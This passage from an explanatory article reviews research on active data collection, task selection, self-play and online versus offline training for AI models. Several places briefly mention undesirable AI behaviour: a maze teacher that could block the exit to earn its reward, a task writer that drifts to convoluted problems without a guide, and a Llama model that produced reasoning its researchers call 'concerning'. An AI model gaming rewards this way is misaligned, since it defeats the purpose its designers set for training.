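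4. Add the new material to the dataset and the simulator, and train again, concentrating on the examples from which the model stands to learn most.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Prioritized training chooses which existing examples to train on and how often, while active collection gathers new ones. Only active collection can take the model beyond its dataset. For example, a spam filter could train on the rarest emails in its dataset a thousand times without ever training on one that consists of a QR code. Active collection should also break the loop in which the assistant visits only Amazon, because it looks for cases that the model gets wrong.

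### A criterion for choosing the next task

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the outer loop should search for the task m with the highest score:

score(m) = C(m, π) + α · Σ D(m, mᵢ) − Σ αₖ · G(m, mₖ)

Here π is the current policy, and a task can be anything from a simulated website to a labelled dataset. (A dataset counts as a task with a single step, in which the model sees an input, gives an answer and receives a reward that falls as its loss rises.)

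The first term, C, is the task's learning potential. It should be high only if the model does not yet fully succeed at the task, can improve efficiently, and would not have to unlearn what it learns from other tasks. The Gradient's article illustrates the last condition with sums in different number bases. "2 + 2" is 4 in base ten and 11 in base three, so a model that is not told the base cannot learn from a mixture of the two.

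The second term rewards diversity by adding up the distances D between the candidate and the best tasks found so far, so that the search does not keep returning to one kind of problem. The third term, called grounding, subtracts the distances G between the candidate and a set of seed tasks that people care about. People can steer the search by changing the weights α and αₖ, which set how much each distance counts.

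A made-up example with all weights set to 1 shows why the search needs grounding.

| Candidate task for the assistant | Learning potential | Diversity | Distance from seed tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another product page on Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A booking form with an unfamiliar design | 6 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| A page of buttons in a random arrangement | 8 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

Without the third term, the page of random buttons would score higher, 13 to 9. The assistant could learn a great deal about such pages, but its users will never need them.

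Jiang and colleagues offer this specification without a finished algorithm that meets it. They leave open how to measure the distances, how the weights should change over time, and how to search an endless space of tasks when each task's learning potential changes as the model learns. Strong grounding can also exclude tasks that look pointless but teach a skill that a useful task requires.

Yiding Jiang doubts that there is a single neat objective for choosing tasks. He expects people to design tasks in their own fields first, and thinks developers may later be able to automate task design by learning from those examples. Researchers have built and tested several parts of the scheme separately.

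### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a model selects inputs from an existing collection and people supply the right answers. This makes it a kind of prioritized training, but it is the clearest example of how much choosing data well can save.

Suppose the correct label is 0 for every number below some unknown threshold between 0 and 1, and 1 for every number above it. A learner can request the label of 0.5, then of the midpoint of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. Each label halves the interval that contains the threshold, so after 10 labels the interval is 1/1,024 wide. If the learner instead gets labels for n random numbers, the nearest ones on either side of the threshold are on average about 1/n away, so it needs about 1,000 labels to get within 0.001. Becoming ten times more precise takes three or four more labels with the halving method and about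 9,000 more with random numbers.

The reduction in labels is often much smaller on real data. Halving works because each label rules out half of the remaining possibilities, which few real tasks allow. Suppose the answer is 1 only inside one interval 0.001 wide and 0 everywhere else. Almost every label is then 0 and rules out very little. Finding the interval takes about 500 labels on average with an orderly search and about 1,000 with a random one. A rare blindspot is more like this interval than the threshold.

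Wrong labels do further damage. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35% of the time, and one early mistake sends the search into the wrong half. Asking five people about each input and taking the majority answer raises the chance of success to about 92%, but this requires 50 labels and works only if the people's mistakes are independent. When an input is ambiguous, the model stays uncertain however many labels it collects, so a learner that always picks the most uncertain input may use up its labels on the inputs it can learn least from.

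The selected examples are also no longer a representative sample of the data the model will handle in use. Jiang and colleagues warn that this can bias the model, and that nobody has a principled account of how such biases would develop when a system collects data for many tasks at once.

### Environments that adapt to the learner

Reinforcement learning simulators often have adjustable settings, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. A "teacher" program can choose the training data by choosing settings that suit the "student" learning to find the exit. The simplest teacher picks settings at random, which already makes students more robust. A better teacher needs a reward for picking useful mazes.

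If the teacher is rewarded when the student fails, it can block the maze's exit. Rewarding the teacher for regret avoids this problem. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the student gets.

| Maze | Best possible reward | Student's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student has mastered it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It has a solution that the student rarely finds | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
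| No path leads to the exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the student tries to minimise regret while the teacher tries to maximise it, and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, then the student has the lowest worst-case regret of any policy. But high regret shows only that the student could do better, and it may not be able to learn how. In a maze far beyond its present ability, the student has high regret but may learn nothing.

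The best possible reward is usually unknown, so practical methods estimate regret. PAIRED (2020) trains a second student and uses the difference between the two students' rewards. Prioritized Level Replay (2021) generates mazes or game levels at random and returns more often to those where rewards differed most from what the student had predicted. ACCEL (2022) also makes small changes to the levels with high estimated regret, so that simple levels gradually become complex. Minqi Jiang helped develop the last two.

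All three have produced students that do well in environments they never trained in. PAIRED's students solved some human-designed mazes that students trained on random mazes failed to solve, although in later comparisons PAIRED often did no better than training on random mazes. On Procgen, a set of video games with endless new levels, Prioritized Level Replay combined with an earlier method scored 76% higher on unseen levels than standard training. ACCEL's students trained in small mazes and then solved about half of a set of mazes more than ten times as large, roughly twice as many as students trained with Prioritized Level Replay.

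The student's behaviour matters as well as the choice of levels. Yiding Jiang reports that he and his co-authors doubled an existing algorithm's performance on unseen Procgen levels by improving how it explored its training levels.

These gains are good evidence that exploration helps a model generalise, but only within one kind of world. For example, a teacher that can only move walls cannot add a staircase, so learning eventually levels off. Jiang and colleagues therefore count such methods as a limited form of active collection.

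### Recording an explorer instead of an expert

Exploration can also take place before training starts. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) let an agent explore a simulated environment without any reward, so it sought variety rather than success at a particular task. They then added a task's rewards to the recordings of this exploration and trained a new agent on them offline. The same recordings can be used for many tasks, because the choice of task does not change what happened after each action.

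Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms trained on data collected by an exploring agent matched or outperformed the best algorithms designed for offline use. This data shows the results of many more actions than an expert's data does, so the new agent has fewer values to guess and less need for caution.

However, the explorer had no information about the later agent's weaknesses, so these results support collecting varied data but do not show that the collection has to adapt to a model's errors. Exploring without a goal is also much easier in a small simulator than on the web, where an agent could explore indefinitely without finding anything useful.

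### Fresh answers or recorded ones

Yiding Jiang distinguishes between choosing which problems to learn from and choosing what to try on each problem. For language models, researchers have tested the second kind most carefully. After pretraining, developers usually train a model on pairs of answers to the same request, with the better answer labeled. In offline training the pairs are fixed in advance, while in online training the model keeps writing new answers and another model judges them.

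*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of training on four public datasets, including summaries and helpful replies. A model with 11 billion parameters labelled the original pairs of answers in place of human judges. The offline method trained a smaller language model directly on these pairs. The online method used them to train a judge, which then chose between the language model's new answers. Both methods used the same loss function and requests.

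Online training reached a higher peak performance than offline training on all four datasets, by a large margin on two of them. It also did better when the models compared had moved equally far from their starting point. This advantage was not guaranteed, because the online method had no extra information about what people prefer.

Covering a wider range of answers does not fully explain the advantage of online training. Tang and colleagues saved every answer from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new model on them offline. It improved little over ordinary offline training on three of the datasets, but came much closer to online training on the fourth, a set of chatbot conversations. Training offline on pairs of excellent answers from the finished online model did not help much either. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the data need to be close to the answers the model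 would currently give, but need not match them exactly.

The benefit therefore comes less from variety than from the model practising on its own current mistakes, as in DAgger. The experiment used small models that were already old in 2024. However, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with Llama 3.1 8B in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They varied how many training updates passed before the model wrote new answers. The table shows the model's accuracy on maths problems and how often GPT-4 preferred its replies to a reference model's, both in percent.

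| When the model wrote its answers | Maths problems | Preferred replies |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Once, before training | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Every update | 58.7 | 83.1 |

For maths, generating new answers every 100 updates was enough, and gave an accuracy of 58.9%. The gap in preferred replies depends on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge instead of the older GPT-4, the shares of preferred replies in the last three rows were 38%, 59% and 60%. Refreshing the answers regularly clearly helps, but constant interaction seems unnecessary.

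### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

Trying new answers may still not teach a model to solve new problems. When a program can check the answers, as in maths and coding, developers often reward a model for each correct one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training extends what a model can do in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

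The models trained this way beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts.

A made-up example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to zero, so the average success rate in a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both (its chance of solving B at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%), while the trained model solves only A.

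Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school maths questions it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. The pattern also appeared in coding, where guessing is nearly impossible. They conclude that this training makes a model find solutions more reliably but does not give it new ones, whereas learning from a stronger model's reasoning can.

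Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a model can gain new abilities even when its pass@256 falls. A problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts during training has an estimated pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically 100%. Training further on that problem cannot raise the score, but it narrows the range of answers the model tries. In their experiment on one 7-billion-parameter model, most of the later training did little except narrow this range. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, single-attempt accuracy on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

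Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable. This alone is weak evidence of a new ability, since a model with a 0.3% chance of success fails 256 times in a row nearly half the time. Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence when they trained the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) agrees that this kind of training can erase rare correct solutions, and argues that discovering new ones also requires methods such as a curriculum, search or tools. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that the training changes which answers a model gives without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open models and fairly short training, so we can learn little from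 it about the effects of much longer training on the largest models. It does show that rewarding successful attempts is a poor way to explore by itself, because the model has to find a solution before training can reinforce it.

### Models that write their own tasks

If a model fails every attempt at a problem, easier problems might lead up to it. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write such problems for itself. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The computer checks its answers.

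The model earns a reward for each correct answer and another for proposing useful tasks. The second reward is the share of its attempts at the task that fail, so a task it always solves earns nothing. A task it never solves also earns nothing. A task it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125.

This covers part of Jiang and colleagues' criterion. The reward is a rough measure of learning potential. For diversity, the prompt includes some of the model's earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. The tasks must be working programs, but nothing else ties them to a particular use.

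Zhao and colleagues tested the resulting models on standard coding and maths problems. The table compares the average of each model's coding and maths scores with that of the best model in their paper trained from the same base model on tasks selected by people.

| Base model | Before | After writing its own tasks | After training on human-selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
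| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

The middle row shows the paper's main result, the highest average of any model of its size in the paper's tests. With the other two base models, tasks selected by people worked slightly better. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, because all three base models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code. The method also improved larger models more, adding 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 with 14 billion, which fits Yiding Jiang's argument that exploration needs good prior knowledge.

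Other researchers soon extended the idea. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that plants bugs in software and then fixes them, and another that looks for pictures and builds visual puzzles from them. Some versions go back to using outside data for guidance. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Few uses labelled examples, and SPICE writes its questions and reference answers from documents.

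### When self-made tasks lose their purpose

Tasks can be hard without being useful. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of training for much longer than earlier studies had, on 3,323 mathematical statements to prove in Lean. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model tried to prove the statements, and a second copy wrote an easier related problem for each one still unproved. A third copy, the guide, scored each new problem for relevance and clarity.

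When the researchers then removed the guide, the writer drifted towards long, convoluted problems. More than 80% of them ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original statements. The prover solved many of these problems but gained less from them. From the results so far, the researchers estimate that the system would eventually prove 67.1% of the original statements with the guide and 65.5% without it, a difference only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the estimates.

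The link to the unproved statements mattered more. When the writer was not given them and had no guide, its problems were hard for the prover but useless, and the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A writer that was given the statements but kept fixed did better, but the prover soon learned to solve all its problems. These comparisons are the most direct evidence that the search must be grounded in target problems and that tasks have to change as the model improves.

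The full system also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, though it made about twice as many attempts. It proved more statements than a model almost 100 times as large, but the larger model had only four attempts at each statement, whereas the smaller one had trained on the same statements for 200 rounds. The comparison therefore does not show that the smaller model is better at mathematics. Still, a proof that passes Lean's check is a real solution, and these results show that well-chosen tasks can keep a model improving after repeated attempts alone stop helping.

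This process can also stop when a model's answers become too similar. When Bailey and colleagues used a training method that quickly made the prover's answers almost identical, the prover either always or never solved a given problem. The writer then received no reward and stopped learning.

### The attraction of noise

A learner that seeks out whatever it finds hard to predict may get stuck on random noise. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in an experiment with two small networks, both of which started with random parameters. A generator writes programs in a language much like Brainfuck, and a learner tries to predict the bytes that they print. The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but it could earn that reward by printing random bytes. Even a perfect predictor has an average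 loss of 8 bits on each random byte, so the learner could not improve on this by training longer.

They instead based the reward on the learner's progress. A program scores highly if training on its output would change the learner's parameters in a similar direction to the learner's recent training. Random bytes score poorly because they change the parameters in no consistent direction, and material the learner has mastered scores poorly because it hardly changes them.

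With this reward, the generator wrote a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. The learner steadily improved at predicting real text, images and music without training on any, and it did so much faster than a learner trained on randomly chosen programs. On text and code, however, it did worse than a learner trained on artificial grammars that people designed with language in mind. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the experiment shows that the principle works but not that it would help a large model. Cowsik and colleagues accept that such training cannot supply facts about the world.

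Measures based on success rates can also misjudge a task's value. If the task is to predict a coin flip, a model will be right half the time however long it trains, and the task will keep earning half the maximum reward. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by running each program twice and rejecting it if the results differ, but a coin-flip program passes that test half the time. The more common error is to undervalue a useful problem. If a model has a 1% chance of solving such a problem on each of eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that it will fail every time and the problem will look impossible.

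### What exploration costs

Each of these estimates takes several attempts at a task that may turn out to be useless. Yiding Jiang describes the resulting trade-off, in which a developer who devotes too many resources to finding new problems will learn little from each, while devoting too many to a few problems will produce a model that does well only on those. The most efficient exploration methods known in theory try to reduce the model's uncertainty directly, but they take too much computation to run exactly on large language models. In mid-2025, he knew of few successful attempts to explore with language models by methods more sophisticated than sampling their usual answers.

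Failed attempts can also do harm, as when a lender makes bad loans or a robot breaks things. Even programs written for practice carry some risk. Zhao and colleagues block code that could damage the computer running it, and report that their Llama model occasionally produced reasoning they call "concerning".

When no program can check an answer, the system also needs a judge, and the judge can be wrong. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge along with the writer and the solver. The judge learns from pairs of answers, and the researchers assume which answer is better based on how the model produced each one. For example, they assume that an answer the model built up from smaller parts is better than one it wrote in a single step. On tasks without a checkable answer, the system scored an average of 8.0 points above earlier methods. It was still improving after ten rounds,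 while the earlier methods got worse after two. But the assumed order will sometimes be wrong, and the judge would then learn to prefer the worse answer.
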